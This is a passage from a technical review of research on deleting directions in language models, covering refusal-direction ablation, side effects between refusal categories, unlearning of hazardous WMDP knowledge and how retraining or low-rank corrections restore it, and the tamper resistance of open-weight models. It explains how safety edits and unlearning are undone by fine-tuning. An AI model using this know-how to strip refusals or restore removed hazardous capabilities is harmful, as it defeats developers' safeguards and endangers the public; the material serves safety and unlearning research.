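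Deleting ten random directions removes 0.24% of each key's squared length on average, so the right answer still scores 0.998. Deleting the ten most damaging directions removes only about 0.35% on average, because the keys are spread almost evenly. Even deleting 2,048 random directions, half of the total, would leave the right answer ahead, with a score of 0.5 against about 0.25 for the best wrong answer.

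A single fact is easy to remove. Deleting its key reduces its score to zero and removes about 1/4,096 of every other key's squared length. But removing 1,000 unrelated facts this way means deleting 1,000 directions, which together hold about a quarter of every other key's squared length.

Facts about one subject might share a direction, but deleting that direction would not necessarily remove the facts. Suppose every chemistry key has a component of 0.6 along a common chemistry direction and 0.8 along a direction of its own. The right answer to a chemistry question scores 1, and the other chemistry answers score 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Deleting the common direction lowers these scores to 0.64 and 0. The gap is still 0.64, so the model still picks the right answer. Deleting the direction would disable chemistry only if a later layer used it as a switch.

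The way researchers test knowledge can also make a model's score depend on only a few directions. A model may store thousands of facts along thousands of directions, but on a multiple-choice exam it has to answer by choosing between a few labels. Deleting the directions for those labels would reduce its score without removing any facts, as happened when Kean and Boix-Adsera deleted the late-layer subspace that Qwen3-8B used to answer "1" or "2".

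### Do the cases fit?

If this account is right, deleting a few directions should often disable two-way judgements and modes of behavior, but not broad knowledge. Other skills should survive the deletion only if they don't depend on the same directions. The computation that comes before those directions should also survive.

Refusal and syllogisms fit this explanation well. Refusing is a mode, and a syllogism is either valid or invalid. Qwen3-8B had apparently computed which before the layer where the deletion took effect.

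Reading text in images seems to work more like a route that information takes through the model. It involved more directions than refusal, and the side effects of editing them varied with the model and the layers edited. In InternVL, a single direction at layer 2 mattered for reading, counting and spatial reasoning, so it was not specific to reading. In Qwen3-VL-4B, deleting directions in layers 17 to 19 affected little except reading.

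The evidence on knowledge supports the prediction, but less strongly. Most factual recall survived Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit, and Bair and colleagues found no small set of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that held hazardous knowledge. But neither group searched for a few directions in the residual stream whose deletion would remove a broad body of knowledge, so the prediction has not been tested directly.

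Arithmetic falls in between. The answer to a sum can be carried by 16 to 32 directions, so deleting them in the model's later layers should disable addition but leave intact the calculation that produces the answer. Nobody has tried this in a large model and also measured its other skills.

Some results don't fit this explanation well. Parity has only two answers, but the search in one small model deleted 140 directions on average, which probably overstates how many the skill needs. Deleting five directions also failed to stop Llama-3.1-8B from refusing on instruction, although refusing is a mode there too. Having only two outcomes may therefore allow a capability to pass through few directions without guaranteeing it, because a model can represent the same outcome in several places.

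Explaining successful deletions by narrow points also risks circular reasoning, because one can always say after a deletion works that the skill had a narrow point. To avoid this, researchers would have to find the narrow points first and then predict which deletions will work. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest applying their search to other tasks, which would help if the search covered many skills and layers.

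### Safety and general learning

Refusal can pass through a few directions even if safety as a whole has no subspace of its own. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a subspace that holds only what a model has learned about safety. Some proposed defences rely on such a subspace. They try to keep a model safe during fine-tuning (further training on new data) by filtering out weight changes that affect the subspace.

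Ponkshe and colleagues studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which was trained to be helpful and safe, and took the output directions along which the weights had changed most as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each weight change that lay inside this subspace. As a control, they kept the part inside a random subspace of the same size.

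The table shows results for two models when the subspace contained a quarter of the directions. Maths is the percentage of school problems answered correctly. Harmfulness is GPT-4o-mini's average rating of answers to harmful requests, from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

| Model and measure | Aligned model | Full fine-tuning | Alignment directions only | Random directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B, maths | 13 | 36 | 21 | 17 |
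| Llama-3.2 1B, harmfulness | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Llama-2 7B, maths | 20 | 30 | 24 | 23 |
| Llama-2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

In Llama-3.2 1B, the alignment directions kept 35% of the gain in maths and 39% of the rise in harmfulness, about twice what random directions kept. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions matter for learning in general. Llama-2 7B fits this conclusion less well, because its alignment directions kept 3.5 times as much of the rise in harmfulness as random directions did, but only a third more of the gain in maths.

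In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models on a mixture of maths problems and harmful answers, with 20% harmful data, and removed the part of the change inside the subspace. They report that maths performance and harmfulness fell together, so the filter made the models safer but also reduced what they learned. The numbers are hard to check because the tables are labelled as the first experiment, which kept that part instead of removing it.

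They also compared the main directions of the different weight changes. In the aligned models, the changes from maths and from harmful fine-tuning overlapped most. The changes from alignment and from harmful fine-tuning were never the closest pair, though they should be if safety had its own subspace, since they move safety in opposite ways.

The last experiment compared activations on 5,000 maths prompts with activations on two sets of 5,000 harmful or toxic prompts. The subspaces for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the maths subspace. This is weak evidence against the idea that a few directions control refusal, because the overlap measure averages over whole subspaces. If two 100-dimensional subspaces share 99 dimensions, their overlap is 0.99, but the direction they don't share could still control refusal.

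Ponkshe and colleagues say their results are compatible with single refusal directions, each of which gives control over one behavior in one version of a model. They argue against the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes safety alone and can be edited without losing useful skills. Their results also suggest that fine-tuning spreads its effects widely. In the two models in the table, keeping only the top 1% of alignment directions preserved at most a tenth of either change.

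### Editing one behavior changes others

When several behaviors depend on the same few directions, changing one behavior is likely to affect the others. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, measured these side effects in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, mostly between kinds of refusal. They used ChatGPT and Gemini to write 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual content, deceptive or malicious, and against policy.

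For each request, they compared a model's activations when it was told to comply and when it was told to follow safety policies strictly. PCA on the differences gave two directions per category. They projected out one category's directions and measured the change in the log-odds of the model answering "REFUSE" instead of "COMPLY". A change of 4 multiplies or divides the odds by about 55. The table gives the average size of the change over the last 12 layers, with each layer edited separately.

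| Model | Same category | Other categories, average | Most affected other category | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 4.61 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 5.11 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 3.20 | 0.021 |

On average, other categories changed 91 to 96% as much as the target. Using fewer directions made the edit more selective but weaker. At one layer of Gemma, deleting one direction changed the target by 2.1 and the others by 1.2, while deleting three changed the target by 4.2 and the others by 5.1. The effects were also asymmetric. Deleting Gemma's directions for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of harmful and sexual requests, but deleting the directions for harmful or sexual requests had little effect on refusals of deceptive ones.

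Sharma and colleagues propose that deleting a subspace has the largest side effects when it overlaps with another subspace and lies close to the directions that separate refusing from complying. The evidence is mixed. The correlation between overlap and effect was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.21 in Mistral-7B. Contrary to the proposal, subspaces further from the refuse-or-comply directions had the stronger effects in several of the larger models.

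Most of the result may have a simpler explanation. All five categories used the same two instructions and two answers, so each pair of directions probably included part of a common refusal switch. The experiment shows that it is hard to edit one kind of refusal without affecting the others, but it is weak evidence that unrelated abilities are entangled.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, added directions for 67 behaviors in three open models and measured how each one affected the other behaviors. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, and the similarity measures they tried could not explain them. However, the unedited model's activations predicted the direction of these effects much better than simple baselines did, so a developer could estimate some of these side effects in advance.

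Training can also create such links. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to couple two behaviors. In these models, adding the direction for one behavior also brought out the other, which did not happen in Qwen3.5-9B without that fine-tuning. Side effects measured in one version of a model may therefore not carry over to the next.

### Features that need several directions

A search for one direction can also fail because the feature has more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature irreducible if it can't be split into lower-dimensional features that are independent of each other or never occur together. Its clearest examples are the circles that models use to represent days of the week and months of the year.

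Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, with Monday at the far right. Deleting the vertical direction leaves only each day's horizontal position. Monday keeps a unique position, but the other six days fall into three pairs, and the two days in each pair share a position. A model that guessed within each pair would identify the day 57% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Deleting both directions would leave it with no information about the day. So when deleting one direction removes only part of a skill, the rest may depend on just one or two more.

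This changes the number of directions but not the explanation, because a circle still occupies only two directions. A model also doesn't necessarily calculate with every circle it has. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B converts months to ordinary numbers before adding them.

### Directions the model doesn't normally use

Changing a model's activations along a direction can have the expected effect even if the model normally works in another way. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is their sum with weights 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output, because the first has a weight of zero and the second is always zero.

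The direction halfway between the first two units is (0.71, 0.71, 0). If we run the network with x = 1 but replace the component along this direction with its value for x = 5, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap works only because it uses information in the disconnected first unit to activate the second, and this makes the direction appear to carry the input.

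The same direction also passes the two tests that Kean and Boix-Adsera used. Deleting it from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0. Keeping only this direction leaves (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output is still 1. In a linear network, the outputs from the two edits add up to the original output. If keeping only a direction preserves the whole output, deleting it must reduce the output to 0, so running both tests gives no more evidence than running one. A transformer's later layers are nonlinear, so running both gives some extra evidence there, but it can't rule out an unused pathway.

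Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small with the indirect-object task, where a sentence mentions two people and the model has to name the one who receives something. They trained a direction inside a feed-forward layer to carry the order of the names. Swapping the component along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output. Such layers have plenty of room for disconnected directions; this one turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output.

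They also show that swapping activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. Such an edit can therefore change a fact even when it is made in a layer that doesn't store that fact, so its success is weak evidence about where the fact is stored.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. They apply the test used on GPT-2 to the third unit of the small network, which clearly carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which can't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which can. Swapping along the second part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so a genuine pathway fails the test.

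That number depends on leaving the shortened direction at a length of 0.45. Scaled back to length one, the direction gives 5, but so does the corresponding part of the supposedly illusory direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, better than the genuine one. So the test can't identify the illusory direction in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions' roles. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix different parts of the network.

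Wu and colleagues also point out that the feed-forward direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued against this objection that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a part can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own.

The dispute matters less for the residual stream, where most of the deletions in the previous sections took place. Swapping a trained direction there changed GPT-2's answer in 74.8% of cases, and Wu and colleagues got about 70% in their own version. Swapping the whole activation at the same place is a useful check on a trained direction. In the feed-forward layer, this slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, which made the trained direction's effect suspicious. In the residual stream, it reduced that preference by 123.6%,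 close to the 140.7% for the trained direction.

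## Does a capability removed this way stay removed?

A capability removed this way usually doesn't stay removed if someone can train the edited model. Deleting a few directions leaves most of what produced the capability in the weights, so a small change may restore it. The best evidence comes from attempts to make models forget hazardous facts, because few researchers have deleted a skill such as reading or logic and then tried to train it back.

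### How small the reversal can be

Projecting k directions out of a weight matrix W gives W′ = W − UUᵀW, where the columns of U are the deleted directions. The edit therefore removed

W − W′ = UUᵀW

This difference has rank at most k, because its outputs all lie in the span of the k deleted directions. Adding it back restores the original matrix exactly. An ordinary rank-k LoRA adapter can therefore make the deletion or undo it. For one direction and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the adapter needs only 8,192 parameters.

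In the three-dimensional example from the first section, deleting u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) turned the column (3, 1, 2) into (1.44, −1.08, 2). The difference is (1.56, 2.08, 0), which is 2.6u, so someone who knew u would need only the number 2.6 to repair the column.

A deletion at every layer changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so restoring them exactly takes one such correction per matrix. Restoring the behavior may take fewer, because one layer writing the missing signal again may be enough.

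This algebra shows that a small reversal exists, but not how easy it is to find. Someone with the original weights could compute it by subtraction, but wouldn't need it. Everyone else has to find the 8,192 numbers by training, which could in principle be as hard as guessing a very long password.

Training has a big advantage over guessing, though. One training step changes W′ by −ηgtᵀ, where t is the input to the matrix, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, and η is the step size. The part of this change along u is −η(u·g)tᵀ, which is zero only if small changes along u don't affect the loss. Nothing in the saved file keeps the edited weights fixed, and the later layers still have the weights that respond to u, so W′ can start writing along u again from the first training step.

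The restoration doesn't have to be exact either. If the deleted component was only a switch, like the one in the previous section's toy model, a single constant would bring the skill back. A high-rank edit isn't necessarily harder to reverse, because a small correction elsewhere in the model may restore the same behavior. Researchers therefore have to measure how durable a removal is.

### The retraining test

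Most of the measurements come from research on unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. Researchers usually start with a forget set, which covers what the model should lose, and a retain set, which covers what it should keep. A common target is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Random guessing would get about 25% of them right.

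The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the forget texts less likely. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) instead trains the model to reduce ‖h − cr‖² on forget texts, where h is the activation at a chosen layer, r is a fixed random direction and c scales r. On retain texts, it keeps the activations close to their original values. The later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the text concerns the forgotten subject. A low test score afterwards could mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the later layers can't access it.

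Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a test to tell these apart. They divide a set of facts into two parts, make the model unlearn both, retrain it on the first part, and measure its accuracy on the second. The facts have to be independent, so that learning the year of one event, for example, doesn't help the model infer the year of another. If accuracy on the second part recovers, the retraining can't have taught those facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

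The test used Llama 3 8B with dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions, and a version of WMDP without duplicates or questions that test skills. The first part had 628 questions and the second had 157. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. For comparison, the original model was retrained the same way. Among unlearned models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set, retraining brought accuracy on the second part to at least 88% of the original model's.

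That ratio somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% and the retrained one 53%, the ratio would be 88%, but the retrained model would have only 80% of the original's margin over chance. Even so, most of the knowledge evidently remained after the removal.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can detect knowledge they knew was hidden. They taught a model the birthdays of invented people by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. This setup is a fair model of deleting a direction late in a network while leaving the earlier computation alone.

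When the researchers instead taught models the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then removed them with gradient difference or wrong answers, the models recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, and much of that could be guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, experiments that teach a model facts and then remove them will make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

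Passing the test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a model could store each fact in a different place, so that recovering some wouldn't recover the others. The test also doesn't suit skills, because training a model on some additions may teach it others, which makes it hard to find two independent parts of arithmetic. Deeb and Roger make the same point about coding. For a skill, it is better to compare the model with a similar one that never had the skill.

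### Why the shared part comes back first

Unlearning one fact tends to damage many similar ones. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, compared the weight changes that affect different facts in a small Llama model. By their measure, unlearning that Paris is the capital of France disrupted the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly as it disrupted the Paris fact itself. The two sentences produce very similar activations, so a change that makes "Paris" less likely mostly affects what they share, such as the concept of a capital. Retraining on other capitals would repair the shared part, and the Paris fact might then return even if it wasn't in the retraining data.

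Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured where these changes occur. They applied PCA to the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B's feed-forward layers on the forget set. A few directions held most of the variance. They call these the dominant components, and the many directions with little variance the minor components.

They then recorded the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining, and calculated what fraction of the change along each component retraining had reversed. For example, if a component was 10 at first, 2 after unlearning and 9 after retraining, the recovery would be 7/8, or about 88%.

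Gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along the dominant components, where retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change. Retraining reversed considerably less along the minor components. The pattern was similar for RMU and other unlearning methods, and when the researchers used LoRA instead of training all the weights.

Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that retraining reverses along a component:

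1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along the component, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a positive constant. The formula follows from a simple linear model. Suppose unlearning has shifted the weight on one component by an amount e. With a squared-error loss, the gradient that pushes the weight back is proportional to σ²e, because the same shift causes larger output errors when the input varies more. Each step then removes a fraction cσ² of the remaining shift. After T steps, the fraction of the original shift that remains is (1 − cσ²)ᵀ, which is close to exp(−cσ²T) when the steps are small.

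If cσ²T is 5 for a dominant component, retraining reverses 1 − e⁻⁵ = 99.3% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, cσ²T is 0.05 and the same retraining reverses 4.9%. Ten times as much retraining would raise that to 39%, and a hundred times as much to 99.3%. By this formula alone, then, moving the change into minor components delays recovery but doesn't prevent it.

Xiao and colleagues have a second argument that longer training might not help. They think minor components mostly hold details specific to individual texts. Retraining on other facts would then push these components in inconsistent directions, and the pushes would largely cancel out.

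The theory is linearised, meaning that it treats changes in activations as proportional to changes in the weights, which is reasonable only for small changes. It also assumes that the retraining texts vary along the same directions as the forgotten ones. The formula therefore explains the order in which components recover better than it predicts how many steps a recovery will take.

### Moving the change to minor components

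Two methods try to make unlearning last by keeping it away from the common directions. Sondej and Yang's method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), filters the weight updates. For a single token, the update to a matrix is proportional to gaᵀ, where a is the activation entering the matrix and g is the gradient at its output. CIR projects the average and the leading principal components out of both vectors before multiplying them. Sondej and Yang used 24 components for the activations and 36 for the gradients. The same operation can delete directions from a model, but applying it to the update protects them, because the update can no longer change how the matrix uses them.

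Sondej and Yang developed CIR after comparing 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining. Forgetting generally survived if it happened before the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, but retraining could reverse later forgetting. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may differ for other models and data.

Xiao and colleagues' method, minor-component unlearning (MCU), changes the unlearning objective instead. It projects the average and the leading components out of the activations before computing the loss, so the loss mainly rewards changes along the minor components. MCU can be combined with CIR and with different unlearning losses, including RMU's and Sondej and Yang's MLP breaking, which trains the outputs of feed-forward layers on forget texts to become perpendicular to their original values.

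The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, using Deeb and Roger's test. Each score is the average probability, in per cent, that the model gives the right answer. The original model scored 57.6 on these questions and 65.1 on general exam questions.

| Method | Cyber, after unlearning | Cyber, after retraining | Exam questions, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
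| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

After RMU, retraining restored about 91% of the original margin over guessing. With the best combination in the table, the model ended with about 20% of that margin and lost almost nothing on exam questions. Adding MCU lowered the score after retraining by only 0.7 points with RMU and 3.8 with MLP breaking, but it made more difference when added to CIR.

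Some of the rise from 20.2 to 37.2 in the second-last row is a return to the level of guessing, so Xiao and colleagues also compared models that had forgotten equally well. These models scored about 24 before retraining. Afterwards, the model with MLP breaking and CIR scored 38.9, and the one that also used MCU scored 32.6. In a rank-matched control, they projected out 32 random directions instead of the 32 leading ones, and the score after retraining was 37.6, no better than with CIR alone. So the benefit depends on which directions the method protects.

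It is less clear that MCU is the best addition to CIR. An appendix reports that combining MLP breaking and CIR with sharpness-aware minimization, an older technique that looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss, gave a lower cybersecurity score after retraining (28.5) than MCU did. On biology questions, MCU had the lower score, 26.4 compared with 31.4. A fifth of the 203 cybersecurity questions is only about 41, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

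These methods are also designed for knowledge made up of many separate facts. Sondej and Yang warn that harmful tendencies such as deception often involve representations common across training texts, so protecting the common directions could also protect the tendency. The same problem probably affects any capability that depends on a few directions. If every syllogism depends on one direction, retraining on almost any syllogisms will push the model to use that direction again. This holds even if the direction varies little on ordinary text, because the retraining would use syllogisms, on which it does vary. Depending on a few directions may therefore make a capability easy to restore as well as easy to delete.

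### Other removals that did not last

In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) use loss curvature to limit side effects. Like Merullo and colleagues, they estimate curvature with K-FAC, but on the retain set. They then change the weights to make the forget texts less likely, taking large steps in directions that barely affect the model's output on the retain texts and small steps in directions that affect it more. In Zephyr-7B, this lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, while accuracy on exam questions fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%.

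None of the three unlearning methods tested withstood fine-tuning. After 200 training steps with eight examples each, nearly all the accuracy on the biology questions had returned. Even training on Wikipedia articles was enough to restore it for RMU and ELM, two earlier methods. The Gauss-Newton method held up better against training on Wikipedia articles, but not against training on biology papers, including those without hazardous content.

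Curvature may explain this difference. For the biology questions, McKinney and colleagues estimated curvature on Wikipedia text, so their edit favoured changes that barely affect the model's performance on that text. Training on similar text would therefore do little to undo them. Performance on biology papers may well depend much more on the same weights, so training on those papers would undo the changes. If this is right, an edit can survive training on some kinds of text but not others, and a test that uses only unrelated text would miss the problem.

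A developer who keeps control of the weights can simply reapply the unlearning after fine-tuning. McKinney and colleagues did this by saving the difference between the unlearned and original weights and adding it again. This lowered accuracy on the biology questions even in models they had fine-tuned on the forget texts. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers could do this each time, but it doesn't help once other people have a copy of the weights.

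Low recovery can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes retraining 11 edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained about 27 percentage points on biology and cybersecurity questions. Some other versions regained little, but only because the edit had ruined the model in general. Resistance to retraining is therefore evidence of a good removal only if the model's other abilities still work.

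Unlearning can itself be a low-rank change in behavior. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that some unlearning acts through specific directions in the activations.

### Deleting directions and then retraining

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) reports the closest test of removing a capability by deleting directions. Das and Roy paired hazardous WMDP questions with harmless rewrites on the same topic and found the directions along which the activations differed most. They removed the part of these directions that overlapped with ordinary text, then projected the rest out of selected weight matrices. The projection acts on a matrix's input and, at full strength, gives W′ = W(I − QQᵀ), where the columns of Q are the deleted directions. This removes WQQᵀ, which again has rank at most k, so a correction of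 the same rank can restore it.

A second stage, called hardening, trains the model for 100 more steps to forget the capability. By default, it changes only 1% of the parameters in the selected matrices, and it is designed to avoid changes that would harm other abilities.

A few directions accounted for most of the effect. In Das and Roy's analysis of rank, accuracy on WMDP was about 52% with one direction, 41% with eight and 40% with 16, all well above guessing. With the final settings, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, which leaves more than a third of its original margin over chance. The model kept about 96% of its performance on general benchmarks. Their method therefore weakened the hazardous knowledge selectively but did not remove it.

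To test whether the loss would last, Das and Roy took edited models with about 40% accuracy and retrained them on questions from the same field. Every model recovered. The model edited with their method recovered more slowly than those edited with gradient ascent or a method that changes activations, but its accuracy still rose substantially, and they describe the recovery as "delayed rather than prevented". They retrained with rank-8 LoRA, which could in principle exactly reverse an eight-direction projection, but not the scattered changes from hardening.

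Hardening may have caused much of the delay, so the experiment doesn't show how much came from deleting the directions. The experiment may also overstate how much knowledge survived. Das and Roy split the WMDP questions at random, and Deeb and Roger had found that some questions in the original set share information, so retraining could have taught the model some of the test answers. Giving the same retraining to a model that had never learned the material would show how much of the recovery was new learning.

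## What would make a removal resist tampering?

Anyone with the weights can delete a safeguard that depends on a few directions. Deleting a skill at a narrow point leaves the computation behind it in place, so further training can restore the skill. A more durable method would have to remove that computation, keep the model from learning it, or make it slow to retrain. Researchers have tried all three approaches, with gains from negligible to large, but no method is guaranteed to resist tampering.

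### Resistance as recovery time

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define resistance as the time an attacker needs to restore a capability by training:

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

Here θ is the released weights, θₜ is the weights after t training steps, and L is the loss on the attacker's data. The threshold ε is the loss at which the capability counts as restored, and E averages over any randomness in the training. A is the attack, which specifies the weights to train, the optimiser and the step size.

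Resistance to a class of attacks is the shortest time any attack in the class takes to recover the removed capability. If three attacks take 900, 400 and 50 steps, the model's resistance is 50 steps, and a fourth attack could lower that number but not raise it. A claim of resistance therefore means little unless it states the class of attacks.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, count an attack as successful only if the model also stays useful for other purposes. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, count training tokens instead of steps and stop when a restricted model predicts medical text as well as an unrestricted one. Because the studies use different attacks and thresholds, we can't rank their methods by the published figures.

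### Why removing information guarantees nothing

Rosati and colleagues show that a model that contains no information about a subject doesn't necessarily need a lot of training to learn it. They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

The paper's simplest example has one relevant weight, a. The input x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct label y equals x, and the model represents each input as z = ax. Suppose a developer releases the model with a = 0. Then z is 0 for every input, so the representation is independent of the label, and no probe of any kind can read the label from it.

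An attacker now trains the model to make z match y, using the loss

½(z − y)² = ½(ax − x)² = ½(a − 1)²

The last step works because x² is always 1. The slope of this loss is a − 1, which is −1 when a = 0. A gradient step of size 1 subtracts the slope from a, which gives a = 0 − (−1) = 1. Now z = x, so every answer is correct after one step.

Recovery is so fast because x still reaches the weight, which only has to start passing it on. The example also applies to filtered training data. If no hazardous text ever influenced a, the weights hold no information about that text, but recovery still takes one step. Any guarantee based on information alone has to cover this model, so it can't rule out recovery in one step.

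Recovery also depends on how the weights respond to training, which can differ between models with identical outputs. Suppose z = abx, where a and b are weights. If a = 0, then z = 0 for every input, whether b is 1 or 0. When b = 1, one training step restores the skill as before. But when both weights are 0, the gradient of the loss is zero for both, so plain gradient training never changes them, though an attacker could change them by other means.

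Rosati and colleagues found a similar difference in a small BERT model. They trained away its ability to tell world news from business news, and retraining took 280 steps to restore it. They then rewrote the weights in a form that produced exactly the same outputs, and the same retraining took 25 steps. A pretrained model with no training on the news task needed about 75. Missing information therefore can't explain why the first retraining took so long. However, the comparison between the two forms comes from a single run.

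This limit applies to guarantees, and Rosati and colleagues don't claim that removing information is useless. Removal may slow many attacks in practice, but a guarantee of tamper resistance would also need assumptions about how the model changes during training.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim of durable removal. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and kept text about biological threats out of the data. Their strictest filter dropped documents that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the documents used in pretraining. A milder version used a classifier to keep some flagged documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

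They then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Training on Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model to produce very different activations on harmful text.

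Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous information that someone supplies. The filtered models did well on questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

Rosati and colleagues retested the unfiltered model and the one with the strictest filter. They trained each for 293 steps on multiple-choice questions from WMDP's biology section and tested it on 100 others. They then rewrote both models' weights so that the filtered model trained faster and the unfiltered model trained more slowly, without changing what either model did before training. The table shows average accuracy (%) over three runs, and the median number of steps before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

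| Model | Form of the weights | Training questions | New questions | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Original | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered | Original | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered | Faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered | Slower | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

Changing the form of the weights eliminated the gap in training accuracy. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of the form in which O'Brien and colleagues released the weights.

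The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. On new questions, the filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one, compared with 15 points before the change, although a 6-point gap on 100 questions could be due to chance. More importantly, resistance depends on the fastest attack, so a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each model. The experiment didn't include a faster version of the unfiltered model, which might have widened the gap again.

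The two studies also trained the models on different material. O'Brien and colleagues used scientific text, while Rosati and colleagues used exam questions, which can teach a model to take the exam without teaching it much biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, so they dropped the ones other models could answer from the options alone. Rosati and colleagues apparently used the full set. Their theory of why the form of the weights matters covers only plain gradient descent, and they note that other optimisers need separate analysis.

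Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Repeating their much longer training on the fastest form of each model would answer more of the question. Until then, *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence of resistance to the attacks O'Brien and colleagues ran, but it doesn't establish the minimum effort other attacks would take.

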